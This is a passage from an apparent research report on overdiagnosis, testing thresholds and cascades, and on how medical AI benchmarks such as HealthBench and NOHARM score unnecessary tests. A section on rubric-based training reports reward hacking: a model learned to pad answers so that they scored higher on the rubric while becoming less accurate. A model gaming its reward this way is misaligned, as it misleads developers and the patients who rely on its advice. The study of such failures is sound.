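The harm from treatment is easier to count. *Thyroid cancer-specific mortality during 2005–2018 in Korea, aftermath of the overdiagnosis issue* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2024) followed 434,228 Korean thyroid cancer patients. About 90 percent had surgery, and two-thirds of all patients had the whole thyroid removed. Nearly 92 percent took thyroid hormone for more than 90 days. *What overdiagnosis looks like* (Lumley, 2014) cites an analysis of more than 15,000 Korean operations in which 11 percent of patients developed hypoparathyroidism, a hormone deficiency that lowers calcium in the blood, and 2 percent had vocal-cord paralysis. At those rates, the 391,879 patients who had surgery in the 2024 study would include about 43,000 with hypoparathyroidism and 8,000 with a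 paralyzed vocal cord.

### Whether the Korean screening saved lives

Some Korean researchers think early detection did help. Choi, Kim and colleagues report in *Long-Term Changes in the Mortality Rates of Thyroid Cancer in Korea* that thyroid cancer deaths rose from 0.19 per 100,000 people in 1985 to 0.77 in 2002, then fell to 0.36 in 2020. They suggest that better treatment and the discovery of advanced as well as small cancers probably explain the fall.

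It is doubtful that early detection was the main cause of the fall in deaths, which began around 2003, before most of the rise in diagnoses. Choi and colleagues cite evidence that the risk of dying of thyroid cancer peaks about 10 and 20 years after surgery, so finding cancers early should take about a decade to have much effect on deaths. Even if early detection caused the entire fall of about 0.4 deaths per 100,000, there were roughly 100 extra diagnoses a year for each death avoided.

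Kim, Choi and colleagues raise the opposite worry, that doctors have missed dangerous cancers since screening declined. Among patients diagnosed in 2013, 0.76 per 1,000 died of thyroid cancer each year, compared with 2.70 per 1,000 among those diagnosed in 2018. This is partly because doctors diagnosed fewer harmless cases, so dangerous ones made up a larger share. Diagnoses fell by 45 percent between 2012 and 2015, which by itself would raise the death rate among patients about 1.8-fold, but the rate rose 3.6-fold. Shorter follow-up could explain some of the rest. The study ended in 2019, so the 2018 figure covers only the first year or two after diagnosis, when the most aggressive cancers kill.

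Deaths in the whole population had not risen by 2020. That is reassuring, but the cancer can take 20 years to kill, so it is too early to rule out that some cases were missed.

The renewed rise in diagnoses since 2015 is also hard to interpret. Jung and colleagues note that doctors did about the same number of thyroid biopsies each year from 2015 to 2019 while cancer cases rose, so more screening may not fully explain the rise. But guidelines had recommended fewer biopsies of small nodules, and choosing more suspicious nodules would also produce more cancers per biopsy. Jung and Jung (2026) caution in *Shifting Cancer Landscapes in Korea* that registry data can't distinguish better detection from a real increase.

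### What scans find by accident

A scan done for something other than cancer screening can also lead to overdiagnosis, and the odds depend on what counts as a finding. *The impact of reporting magnetic resonance imaging incidental findings* cites a meta-analysis in which MRI of the brain and body showed something potentially serious in 3.9 percent of nearly 28,000 adults without symptoms, or 12.8 percent if findings of uncertain importance are included. When radiologists systematically reviewed the scans of 1,000 people in the UK Biobank health study, the figure was about 18 percent.

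Reviews that count every unexpected finding give still higher rates. *Potentially serious incidental findings on brain and body magnetic resonance imaging* compares its estimate for brain MRI with another review's figure of 22 percent, which is about ten times as high, mostly because it includes findings of no medical importance.

Few incidental findings turn out to be cancer, at least in parts of the body where cancer is rare. In *Incidental findings associated with MRI of the hand and wrist*, 22.9 percent of 2,138 scans showed something unexpected, and 3.1 percent showed something that needed further investigation or treatment. Three findings were malignant, about one for every 700 scans.

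Cancer is more common among sicker patients, so the rates found when they are scanned would be far too high for a healthy person who asks an assistant about a full-body scan. *Prevalence and Significance of Incidental PET/CT Findings of Cancer* covers 4,450 people who had scans for blood cancers. Doctors found a second cancer in 63 of them (1.4 percent), although pathologists confirmed only 39. More than a fifth of the 63 were in the thyroid. *Diagnosis of cancer in the Emergency Department*, a review of several studies, gives rates of 15.9 to 43 percent for incidental findings on CT scans and 3.4 to 15 percent for previously unknown cancers.

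A malignant finding can still be an overdiagnosis. If a patient with advanced lymphoma also has a small thyroid cancer, the lymphoma may well kill the patient before the thyroid cancer causes any harm.

### What an evaluation of an assistant can count

Developers will replace an assistant many times before anyone could follow its users for 15 years. But within a year or two, researchers can compare new diagnoses among people with and without access to it. They would need to record each cancer's type, stage and size, and whether symptoms or a test led to the diagnosis. Stage alone could mislead them, since most of Korea's extra thyroid cancers were "regional" and would have seemed worth finding.

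After one year, the extra diagnoses include both overdiagnoses and cancers found early. Long-term studies can give a rough idea of the proportions. If an assistant led to 100 extra prostate cancer diagnoses in men aged 70, about 32 would be overdiagnoses by the CAP estimate and 82 by the UK model. An evaluation should report both figures until researchers settle the dispute.

The treatment that follows matters as much as the diagnosis. In England and Wales, about 8 percent of men with low-risk prostate cancer had surgery or other radical treatment in 2021, while about 90 percent of Korean thyroid cancer patients had surgery. At the Korean rate, the same number of overdiagnoses could lead to more than ten times as many operations.

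Researchers also need to record why patients had each treatment. For example, 2.4 percent of the men Kim and colleagues followed after a PSA test had a prostatectomy, but some of these operations may have been for reasons other than cancer.

Cancer diagnoses are rare enough that a small study could miss even a large increase. US doctors diagnose papillary thyroid cancer in about 18 of every 100,000 people a year. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling of that rate within a year, a trial would need about 130,000 people in each group. Ultrasounds and biopsies are much more common than cancers, so a smaller trial could detect an increase in them.

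## Which thresholds decide whether a test helps or harms

A test that reliably detects a treatable disease can still do more harm than good if very few of the people tested have the disease. The testing threshold is the probability of disease above which testing should, on average, do more good than harm. Cascades and overdiagnosis both raise this threshold, so an assistant that ignores them will recommend a test to some people who would be better off without it.

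### How to calculate a testing threshold

The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer derived the threshold in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). They considered a doctor who could leave a patient untreated, treat immediately, or order a test and treat only if it was positive. The best choice depends on the probability of disease and on five other quantities:

- Se is the test's sensitivity.
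- Sp is its specificity.
- B is the benefit of treating someone who has the disease.
- H is the harm of treating someone who does not.
- T is the harm of the test itself, including its cost and inconvenience.

B, H and T need a common unit, such as days of healthy life. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* (Böttcher and Felder, 2025) uses money instead, by putting a price on a year of healthy life.

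Let p be the probability that the patient has the disease. The test leads to useful treatment with probability p × Se and to needless treatment with probability (1 − p) × (1 − Sp), and the patient bears the harm T either way. Compared with no test and no treatment, the expected gain is

p × Se × B − (1 − p) × (1 − Sp) × H − T

Testing breaks even where this gain is zero. Solving for p gives

testing threshold = [(1 − Sp) × H + T] ÷ [(1 − Sp) × H + Se × B]

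There is also an upper threshold, above which the doctor should treat without testing because false negatives would leave too many sick people untreated. Treating everyone gains p × B − (1 − p) × H on average, which equals the gain from testing at

upper threshold = [Sp × H − T] ÷ [Sp × H + (1 − Se) × B]

For example, suppose sensitivity and specificity are 0.9, B is 100 days, H is 2 days and T is 0.1 days. The test is then worth doing when the probability of disease is between 0.33 and 14.4 percent. A more harmful test narrows this range from both ends. If T exceeded about 1.6 days, nobody should have the test, because either treating without testing or doing nothing would be better at every probability.

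The upper threshold matters little for a healthy person who asks about screening, since no surgeon would remove a prostate without a test. It matters more when the patient is very ill. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) describes a study of tuberculosis in people with HIV. Clinicians read cases in which the probability of the disease varied, and said whether they would test, treat or do neither. The researchers combined the answers with the accuracy of a rapid test to calculate both thresholds.

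| Hospital patient with possible tuberculosis | Test above | Treat without testing above |
|---|---:|---:|
| Stable | 8.2% | 97% |
| Unstable | 0.08% | 23% |

The testing threshold is about a hundred times lower for the unstable patient, although the disease and the test are the same. An assistant therefore needs information about how sick the patient is, as well as the probability of disease, to decide whether to recommend the test. The calculation left out the harm of the test. This omission matters most at the 0.08 percent threshold, where 1,250 patients would be tested for each one who had tuberculosis.

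### Adding the cascade

In Pauker and Kassirer's method a positive result leads straight to treatment, but a positive screening test usually leads to another test. The following extension is an original derivation, not a published formula. It makes three changes:

- H becomes the expected harm of following up a false positive, including all the later steps.
- The harm of testing grows by q × I, where q is the probability of an incidental finding and I is the average net harm of pursuing one.
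- B becomes (1 − d) × B − d × O, where d is the overdiagnosed share of detected cases (which researchers estimate from screening trials and population trends) and O is the harm of treating an overdiagnosed case.

The result is

cascade-adjusted threshold = [(1 − Sp) × H + T + q × I] ÷ [(1 − Sp) × H + Se × ((1 − d) × B − d × O)]

We can calculate H step by step. Suppose every patient with a false positive has a second test and loses 1 day of healthy life to it. One in ten of these patients tests positive again and has an invasive procedure, losing 8 more days. One in ten of those who have the procedure then has needless treatment and loses another 20 days. H is 1 + 0.1 × (8 + 0.1 × 20), or 2 days.

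Doctors can reduce H by changing the order of the tests. Böttcher and Felder show that if doctors treat only when every test is positive, the order does not affect who receives treatment, but it does affect how many people go through the more harmful tests. Starting with a harmless test that is rarely positive therefore reduces harm. Their calculation and the figure of 2 days both assume that the tests' errors are independent. If the same harmless abnormality causes false positives on both tests, more people will reach the invasive procedure than if the errors were independent.

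The next table uses the same test as before, with illustrative values of q = 0.1, I = 1, d = 0.2 and O = 20.

| Harms included | Testing threshold | Roughly |
|---|---:|---:|
| The test itself | 0.11% | 1 in 900 |
| Also false positives | 0.33% | 1 in 300 |
| Also incidental findings | 0.44% | 1 in 225 |
| Also overdiagnosis | 0.58% | 1 in 170 |

Now suppose 1,000 people take the test and 3 of them have the disease. The test detects 2.7 cases on average, which gains the group 270 days, and the testing itself takes 100 days, leaving 170. Following up about 100 false positives takes another 199 days and incidental findings take 100, so the group loses 129 days overall. With overdiagnosis included, the loss is 194 days.

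A more accurate test lowers the threshold, but only up to a point. Raising the specificity to 0.95 lowers it from 0.44 percent to 0.33 percent, while raising the sensitivity to 0.95 lowers it only to 0.42 percent. Even a test with no false positives would have a threshold of 0.22 percent, because the test itself and the incidental findings would still do harm.

Overdiagnosis barely changes the threshold when it is uncommon but raises it sharply when it is common. For prostate cancers found by screening at age 70, d is 0.32 by the CAP estimate and 0.82 by the UK model. With the other values unchanged, the threshold is 0.72 percent for the first estimate and 24 percent for the second. If d were above about 0.83, no probability of disease would justify the test. These thresholds don't apply to the PSA test, because the values of B and O are not estimates for prostate cancer. But they show that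 whether a screening test is worth having can depend on which disputed estimate of d is right.

The formula also assumes that the benefit of treatment doesn't depend on how likely the disease was. *The threshold model revisited* describes a version without that assumption. Disease that a test finds in a person without symptoms may be milder than the same disease in someone with symptoms. If so, using the benefit measured in patients with symptoms makes the threshold for people without them too low.

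### Where the values come from

Researchers can measure some of these quantities directly. In the earlier example of screening for atrial fibrillation, about 106 people would need an ECG for each case found, and about 4 of them would have a false alarm. If a fifth of tracings show some other abnormality, as the large study of routine ECGs suggests, about 21 of the 106 would have one. These incidental abnormalities could therefore do more harm than false alarms, but a study of the test's accuracy for atrial fibrillation would count only the false alarms.

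Studies of cascades measure the two together. At the rates in the Medicare and Ontario studies, there would be 6 to 13 extra follow-up services for each case of atrial fibrillation found. Some of these services would be proper care for the condition. Whether the ECG is worthwhile then depends on how much the patient gains from finding the condition now rather than later, which is the hardest of these quantities to measure.

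Asking doctors for a threshold cannot replace measuring the benefit. De Rooij and colleagues found that most physicians would not treat possible tuberculosis below a probability of 20 to 50 percent, while calculations from benefits and harms mostly gave 2 to 3 percent. One explanation is that doctors feel worse about causing harm than about allowing it. In a small Rwandan study, including regret and cost raised the calculated threshold from 2.8 to 11.9 percent, still far below the 52.5 percent participants gave intuitively. With incidental findings, doctors often make the opposite error and investigate too readily, for fear of missing something. An assistant that learned from doctors' decisions could make both errors.

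### Four decisions between a worry and a treatment

A patient may pass four cut-offs on the way to treatment. The patient decides whether to seek care, a clinician decides whether to order a test, someone labels the result normal or abnormal, and a clinician decides whether to act on it. Only people who pass one cut-off reach the next, so changing an early one also affects who reaches the later ones.

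Suppose a clinic tests 1,000 patients, 5 percent of whom have the disease. An assistant then prompts another 1,000 people to come in for the same test, but only 0.2 percent of them have the disease.

| | Usual patients | Patients the assistant prompted |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cases detected | 45 | 1.8 |
| False positives | 95 | 99.8 |
| Net effect, in days of healthy life | +4,110 | −220 |

The net effects use the earlier values and leave out overdiagnosis. Across all 2,000 people, the test gains about 2 days per person, so an evaluation based only on the average would miss the harm to the second group. The clinic could easily miss it too, because a positive result means a 32 percent chance of disease in the usual patients but less than 2 percent in the new ones, and doctors often don't know that AI prompted a visit.

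The cut-off for seeking care can also be too high. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) cites a stress test in which ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of up to 52 percent of emergency vignettes. Other models have recommended too many visits for minor problems. An assistant that makes both mistakes needs to get better at distinguishing emergencies from minor problems, because moving its cut-off would reduce one mistake only by increasing the other. The stress test measured errors at ChatGPT Health's existing cut-off, so it can't show how many extra visits a lower cut-off would cause for each additional emergency caught.

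### Moving the cut-off for lung nodules

The evidence is better on what happens when researchers move the cut-off for an abnormal scan. CT screening for lung cancer often shows nodules, small spots of tissue that are usually harmless. The large US National Lung Screening Trial counted any nodule of at least 4 millimeters as a positive result. According to *Recommendations for Implementing Lung Cancer Screening with Low-Dose Computed Tomography in Europe*, this led to a recall rate of 27 percent, and only 3.8 percent of the positive results were cancer.

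In 2014 the American College of Radiology released Lung-RADS, a system for classifying these scans. It raised the cut-off on a first scan from a greatest diameter of 4 millimeters to an average diameter of 6 millimeters, as *Performance of Lung-RADS in different target populations* describes. In *Performance of Lung-RADS in the National Lung Screening Trial*, Pinsky, Gierada and colleagues (2015) applied the new rules to the trial's existing scans.

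| | False-positive rate | Sensitivity |
|---|---:|---:|
| First scan, trial rules | 26.6% | 93.5% |
| First scan, Lung-RADS | 12.8% | 84.9% |
| Later scans, trial rules | 21.8% | 93.8% |
| Later scans, Lung-RADS | 5.3% | 78.6% |

The recall rate and predictive value imply that about 1.1 percent of participants had lung cancer at the first scan. At that rate, the new rules would avoid about 1,365 false positives and miss about 9 more cancers for every 10,000 people, or roughly 145 false positives avoided for each additional cancer missed. The higher cut-off is better if missing a cancer is less than roughly 145 times as harmful as a false positive. A later scan may still catch the missed cancer, in which case the harm comes only from the delay.

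People with solid nodules just below the newer cut-offs seem to have about the same cancer risk as people with no nodules, though they may worry far more. Creamer, Horst and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of volume and diameter thresholds in malignancy prediction of solid nodules*, followed 11,355 people at high risk of lung cancer for at least three years after a first scan. Cancer appeared in 0.88 percent of those whose solid nodules were smaller than 6 millimeters and in 0.77 percent of those with no nodules, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

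British guidelines recommend measuring volume where possible and repeating the scan after three months if a solid nodule is at least 80 cubic millimeters. Raising this threshold to 100 cubic millimeters, which roughly corresponds to a diameter of 6 millimeters, would have spared the repeat scan for 427 people, 4 of whom had cancer. Creamer and colleagues counted one missed cancer as equal to 50 needless follow-up scans. By that standard, the change was slightly favorable, but the difference was not statistically significant.

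They also examined the cut-off for referring a patient with a nodule to specialists for further investigation. One rule is to refer everyone with a nodule of at least 300 cubic millimeters. Another also requires a cancer risk of at least 10 percent on the Brock score, which combines nodule size with features such as location. The added requirement reduced unnecessary referrals from 359 to 198 but delayed the diagnosis of 13 of 152 cancers.

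Those 13 patients would have had another scan after three months. In earlier work by the same group, 88 percent of the cancers diagnosed after a scan at three to six months were still at stage 1, the earliest. That suggests the delay usually does little harm, provided the patient comes back. An assistant that told such a patient not to worry, without mentioning the repeat scan, would remove the safeguard that makes the higher cut-off acceptable.

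A repeat scan also lets doctors avoid calling every nodule either normal or abnormal. NELSON, a Dutch-Belgian screening trial, classed doubtful nodules as indeterminate and used their growth to settle the result. Only 2.6 percent of first screens were positive, and 36 percent of those turned out to be cancer. But people with indeterminate nodules still needed another scan, so the fall in positive results overstates the fall in follow-up.

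Most of this evidence comes from applying new rules to old scans, so it can't show whether patients lived longer or worried less. The Watch the Spot trial could give a more direct answer. It randomly assigned health care sites to more or less intensive surveillance of small lung nodules and enrolled 34,686 people (*Baseline Characteristics of Participants and Pulmonary Nodules*).

### Moving the cut-off for thyroid biopsies

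Radiologists grade thyroid nodules by their appearance on ultrasound, and most guidelines then use size to decide which ones need a needle biopsy. *Diagnostic performances and unnecessary US-FNA rates of various TIRADS* (Huh, Lee and colleagues, 2020) kept three grading systems but replaced their size cut-offs with the generally higher ones of the American College of Radiology. It tested each system with both sets of cut-offs on 1,384 nodules, of which 291 were malignant.

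The next table compares these changes with those for lung nodules. The third column shows how many cancers the new rule would miss or diagnose later.

| Change in the rule | Needless follow-up avoided | Cancers missed or delayed | Avoided per cancer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lung scan positive at 6 mm instead of 4 mm, per 10,000 people | 1,365 false positives | 9 | 145 |
| Repeat lung scan at 100 mm³ instead of 80 mm³ | 423 scans | 4 | 106 |
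| Risk score added to an 8 mm cut-off for lung referral | 1,348 referrals | 28 | 48 |
| Thyroid biopsy, European categories | 131 biopsies | 4 | 33 |
| Risk score added to a 300 mm³ cut-off for lung referral | 161 referrals | 13 | 12 |
| Thyroid biopsy, Kwak categories | 318 biopsies | 26 | 12 |
| Thyroid biopsy, American Thyroid Association categories | 408 biopsies | 38 | 11 |

The same risk score avoided four times as many referrals per delayed cancer when the original cut-off was 8 millimeters as when it was 300 cubic millimeters. The volume rule had already excluded most of the harmless nodules, so the score had fewer unnecessary referrals left to avoid. A cut-off that clearly improves on the existing rule in one clinic may therefore add little in another.

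The thyroid figures probably understate how many biopsies the higher cut-offs would avoid per cancer in ordinary practice. Huh and colleagues studied nodules that doctors had already chosen to biopsy, and 21 percent were malignant. *Evaluation and Management of Thyroid Nodules* (Moorthy, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) reports that fewer than 10 percent of thyroid nodules are malignant. If 10 percent were malignant, the ratio in the last row would rise from 11 to about 26.

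*Reducing the number of unnecessary thyroid biopsies while improving diagnostic accuracy*, by Grani, Lamartina and colleagues, reports a better ratio at an Italian hospital. The American College of Radiology's rules would have avoided 268 of 502 biopsies. Six of those 268 nodules were malignant, so the rules would have avoided about 44 needless biopsies for each cancer missed. The paper gives a false-negative rate of 2.2 percent, which is the share of skipped nodules that were malignant. The share of all cancers that the rules missed would be higher.

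*Comparison of the Diagnostic Performance of ACR TI-RADS and EU-TI-RADS* describes 14 cancers that both sets of rules missed, mainly because of the rules' size limits rather than a failure to recognize a suspicious appearance. Thirteen of the cancers were small. An AI system that read the images perfectly would still have missed most of them if it followed the same rules.

But missing a thyroid cancer may be good for the patient. If Francis and colleagues' estimate of overdiagnosis applied to the 38 cancers in the last row of the table, only 2 to 11 would have been fatal without treatment. The rule would have spared many of the other patients an operation they didn't need. These nodules were large enough that doctors biopsied them, so they may have been more dangerous than average. Even so, a study that counts every missed cancer as a failure will make lower cut-offs look better than they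 are.

Guidelines are moving toward larger size cut-offs for thyroid nodules. The British Thyroid Association's 2014 guidelines recommended a biopsy for every nodule that looked indeterminate or suspicious, whatever its size. Moorthy and colleagues' consensus statement suggests that doctors can discharge patients with indeterminate nodules under 1 centimeter if they have no symptoms or other worrying signs.

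The statement also covers nodules found by chance on CT or MRI scans. For most patients aged 35 or over, it recommends an ultrasound only if the nodule is at least 1.5 centimeters wide. If the nodule doesn't qualify, the radiologist should leave it out of the scan report's conclusion, presumably to prevent a cascade of further tests.

### Which thresholds an assistant controls

Assistants don't set the size at which a radiologist calls a nodule abnormal, but they can undo the radiologist's decision not to flag one. Patients who use chatbots to understand lab results can just as easily paste in a whole scan report. If the report mentions an 8-millimeter thyroid nodule in its body but not in its conclusion, an assistant that summarizes every abnormality will point it out to the patient, who may then ask for the ultrasound that the guideline was meant to prevent.

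| Decision | Who usually makes it | What an assistant can change |
|---|---|---|
| Seek care | Patient | Whether and how soon the patient goes |
| Order a test | Clinician | Which tests the patient requests or the clinician considers |
| Call a result abnormal | Laboratory or radiologist | How seriously the patient or clinician takes the result |
| Act on a finding | Clinician, often a specialist | Whether the patient asks for more, and what the clinician considers |

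For healthy people, the decision to order a test probably matters most. Better decisions later can reduce the harm from false positives, but they can't remove the harm of the test itself. In the worked example, a person with a 0.2 percent chance of disease would be better off without the test even if it never gave a false positive. An assistant can avoid the cascade by not suggesting the test, and it usually has the patient's age and symptoms at that point.

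For people with symptoms, the decision to seek care matters more, because someone who stays home with a heart attack never reaches the later cut-offs. A public assistant also has the most direct influence over this decision, although participants in Bean and colleagues' study chose the right level of care no more often with an assistant than without one. An assistant has the least control over decisions to operate or prescribe, unless it is advising the clinician who makes them.

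### Whether a model can use a stated trade-off

A hospital might try to set an assistant's threshold by telling it how bad each kind of error is. Liu and colleagues tested whether this works. They gave four open-weight models short descriptions of 768 women from a public diabetes dataset and asked for a one-word answer, high or low, on each woman's risk of developing diabetes. The prompt also stated how bad it was to miss a future case compared with raising a false alarm.

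The stated harms imply a threshold for action. When no further test is available, acting is worthwhile if the probability of disease exceeds H ÷ (H + B), where H is the harm of a false alarm and B is the benefit of catching a case. The model should therefore answer "high" for any risk above about 5 percent if a missed case is 20 times as harmful as a false alarm, but only above about 95 percent if a false alarm is 20 times as harmful as a missed case.

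Liu and colleagues tested 12 combinations of model and wording, using three wordings of the statement and 11 cost ratios. They checked whether raising the cost of a missed case from 2 to 20 times that of a false alarm moved the model toward "high", and whether the same increase in the cost of a false alarm moved it toward "low". Only the two larger models, Qwen-2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, passed, and only with the original wording. Both failed with each of the other two wordings, which expressed the same costs differently.

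In most of the failures, a larger number pushed the answer in the same direction whichever error it described. In one, the model moved toward "low" when missed cases became more costly. The two successful combinations also passed a stricter check of whether each woman's answers shifted in the right order across the whole range of costs. They did so for about 78 percent of the women with the Llama model and 85 percent with the Qwen model.

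The models had the information they needed. The researchers could use the models' internal activations to predict who would develop diabetes about as well as conventional statistical methods can, and to tell which error the prompt had described as worse. But the models mostly failed to combine these two pieces of information.

A model always has some threshold, even when nobody has chosen one. When they were not told how to weigh missed cases against false alarms, all four models tended to answer "high". They flagged 88 to 98 percent of the women who would develop diabetes, but also 51 to 72 percent of those who would not.

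These results may not apply to current assistants, because the models were small by today's standards, answered in one word without reasoning first, and were tested on only one dataset. The question was also a little unfair, since someone asked whether a patient's risk is high could reasonably ignore how harmful an error would be. That harm affects what to do about the risk, not how large it is. This could explain why a model didn't respond to the harm of errors, but not why it responded in the wrong direction. A hospital that wants a more cautious or more restrained assistant should therefore test several wordings of its instructions to check that they have the intended effect. The same applies to the prompts that reduced costs for Aran's models, since a model could cut costs without weighing what each test was worth.

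Another approach has the model estimate probabilities and leaves the weighing to ordinary software. The system in *Timely Clinical Diagnosis through Active Test Selection* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) works partly this way. A language model estimates the probability of disease and simulates the likely results of each available test. A formula then picks the test that should change the estimate most for its cost, and testing stops when no remaining test is likely to change it enough.

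The system's rule for "enough" depends on how far the estimate is from 50 percent. That suits a system built to give the most likely diagnosis, but 50 percent has no special importance in deciding whether to test or treat. With a benefit of 100 days and a harm of 2 days, treatment is worthwhile above 2 percent. A developer could instead calculate thresholds from benefits and harms, but would need values of B, H and the other quantities for each test. For most of the blood tests that assistants add to their plans, even the size of the cascade is unknown.

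## How current benchmarks score missed and unnecessary care

Developers compare versions of an assistant partly by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a set grading method. Some developers also train models on the grades. A benchmark that rewards recommending needed tests without penalizing unneeded ones can therefore lead assistants to recommend too many tests.

### Multiple-choice exams

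Early medical benchmarks such as MedQA were multiple-choice exams. A question might describe a patient with back pain and offer an MRI, a blood test, surgery or exercise as the next step. A model loses one mark whether it picks the MRI for a patient who only needs exercise or picks exercise for a patient who needs the MRI, whatever the consequences.

An exam also can't detect whether a model would add an unneeded blood panel or referral to a correct answer, because the model only picks one option. That habit made the AI plans in Aran's comparison so expensive. Ashrafi, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue in *OpenMTB-Audit* that exam scores don't capture what safe clinical work requires. They also note that performance on MedHELM, a broader collection of medical evaluations, varies substantially from task to task. But even a broad collection is little help in judging unneeded testing unless one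 of its tasks measures it.

### Rubrics mostly reward additions

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, grades open-ended answers instead. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, describe it as 5,000 conversations, each with its own rubric (a list of criteria with points), from a group of 262 physicians. A criterion can be worth anything from −10 to 10 points. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) gives the scoring rule:

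score = (sum of points for all criteria the answer meets, including negative ones) ÷ (sum of all positive points)

A rubric can penalize an unneeded test only if its author thought of that test in advance. Scores below 0 count as 0.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, had a language model sort HealthBench criteria by what they check.

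| What the criteria check | Share of HealthBench points |
|---|---:|
| The answer includes particular facts or topics | 48.9% |
| The answer includes safety advice | 18.6% |
| The answer has a suitable style | 8.6% |
| The answer avoids factual errors | 7.8% |
| The answer avoids other unwanted content | 14.7% |
| Other | 1.4% |

About 76 percent of the points depend on including something and 22.5 percent on avoiding something. In a second set of medical rubrics, which language models wrote, the shares were 90.2 and 8.6 percent.

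Mahmoud and colleagues did not count the criteria that penalize excess testing. Most of these would fall under "other unwanted content", which also covers unrelated mistakes, such as listing a hormonal contraceptive as non-hormonal. So the share for excess testing is probably well below 15 percent. The safety category carries more points than that, and one of its typical criteria rewards telling the user to see a health professional, which means rewarding unnecessary care when the user doesn't need a visit.

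Some penalties probably also apply when an answer leaves something out, because penalties seem to make up more of the points than the 22.5 percent for avoiding something. Mahmoud and colleagues scored the same answers with and without credit for avoiding penalties, and the difference implies that penalties make up about a third of the points in an average rubric.

Farrow and colleagues tested whether rubrics catch errors. They had a model insert one error into an answer without changing the rest, then graded both versions. The 13 types of error included over-triage, which means urging someone to get immediate care for a problem that doesn't need it, and adding a diagnosis that the evidence didn't support. Most often, the two versions got the same score. With each tie counted as half a win, the original answer won about 60 percent of comparisons under HealthBench rubrics, compared with 50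 percent expected by chance.

Rubrics often covered under-triage, but rubric writers found it harder to anticipate errors that add something to an answer. A physician can list the few things a patient needs more easily than the hundreds of tests the patient doesn't need. When Farrow and colleagues added a criterion specifically for over-triage, the grader caught 86.4 percent of it. Over-triage is therefore fairly easy to detect with a criterion for it, although graders told which errors to look for also flagged some of the original answers.

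HealthBench Professional, released in 2026, has 525 tasks from 190 physicians, based on questions that clinicians ask. Its rubrics average only 2.16 criteria per task, compared with 11.45 in the HealthBench conversations that Farrow and colleagues sampled. With about two criteria per task, there is little room to penalize any particular medical test, and the rubrics were hardly better than chance at distinguishing the original answers from the altered ones. Some benchmarks do cover excess care. *LiveMedBench* (2026), for example, has unnecessary trips to the emergency room as one of its error categories.

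### When a penalty reverses the ranking

Suppose a rubric lists ten things a good plan should include, gives 1 point for each and has no penalties. One assistant lists as many tests as it can. Its plan includes all ten items plus six tests the patient doesn't need, and it scores 10 out of 10. A second assistant's plan includes seven of the items and nothing unneeded, and it scores 7.

If the rubric takes off *p* points for each unneeded test, the exhaustive plan scores 10 − 6*p*, and the focused plan wins when *p* is above 0.5. In general, the focused plan wins when

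penalty per test > (extra wanted items in the longer plan) ÷ (extra unneeded tests that the rubric names)

The denominator includes only the tests that the rubric lists. If the rubric lists only two of the six, the penalty must exceed 1.5 points.

| Penalty per unneeded test | Exhaustive plan, rubric names all 6 | Exhaustive plan, rubric names 2 | Focused plan |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 7 |
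| 0.5 | 7 | 9 | 7 |
| 1 | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| 2 | 0 | 6 | 7 |

The exhaustive plan should sometimes score higher. If one of the three items missing from the focused plan is a test that would reveal a heart attack, the rubric's author might give it 8 points instead of 1. Even if the rubric named all six unneeded tests, the penalty for each would then have to exceed 1.67 points for the focused plan to score higher.

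Models can learn to exploit this kind of rubric without anyone intending it. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small model using rubric scores as the reward, and its answers nearly tripled in length. AI judges that applied the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts, but without the rubric they preferred the original model on 78.4 percent. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. The effect was weaker on HealthBench, whose rubrics have more penalties. The researchers did not count how many tests the answers recommended. Bergamaschi and colleagues similarly worried that their own grader might favor exhaustive plans.

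### Penalties for length

HealthBench Professional also corrects scores for long answers. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives a rate equivalent to about 2.9 points out of 100 for every 1,000 characters, and *MDIA* (2026) puts the break-even length at 2,000 characters. The KMed-31B report also applies a steeper correction to HealthBench Hard, a difficult part of the original benchmark. Answers there averaged about 4,100 characters for KMed-31B, a medical model, and 1,700 for GPT-5.6-sol. The correction dropped KMed-31B to 25 points, below GPT-5.6-sol at 41 and Claude Opus 5 at 32, neither of which had outranked it before.

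To discourage unneeded tests, a benchmark has to count tests, because correcting scores for length does little to discourage them. "Order a CT scan of the chest" takes about 30 characters, which lowers a HealthBench Professional score by less than a tenth of a point. Explaining why the patient doesn't need the scan might take 300 characters and lower the score by almost a full point. *MDIA* warns that the correction may also penalize useful content, such as the reasons a treatment would be unsafe for a particular patient.

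### Harm ratings for each action

NOHARM comes closer to doing this. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) bases the benchmark on 100 real cases, with details altered for privacy, in which a primary care physician had written to a specialist for advice. Language models proposed possible actions for each case, and physicians narrowed these down to 4,249, or about 42 per case. Three physicians then rated each action from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or more means the action is appropriate and leaving it out could harm the patient, while 3 or less means doing it could harm the patient. Ratings from 4 to 6 are equivocal, so neither doing the action nor leaving it out counts as harm.

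The main score combines two measures. Precision is the share of the assistant's recommendations that are appropriate, and recall is the share of appropriate actions that it recommends. Both are weighted by severity, with mild, moderate and severe harms counting 1, 8 and 24. Equivocal actions count one-third. The score is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The exhaustive and focused plans show how much depends on the ratings. Suppose omitting any of the ten wanted items would cause mild harm. Equivocal actions presumably lower precision because they aren't appropriate.

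| Rating of the six unneeded tests | Exhaustive plan | Focused plan |
|---|---:|---:|
| Equivocal | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Mildly harmful | 0.77 | 0.82 |

The focused plan scores higher only if the panel judges the unneeded tests harmful. Even then, if the tests are only mildly harmful and leaving out a wanted item would cause moderate harm, the exhaustive plan scores 0.96 and the focused plan 0.82. At these weights, 72 equivocal tests count as much as one severe error.

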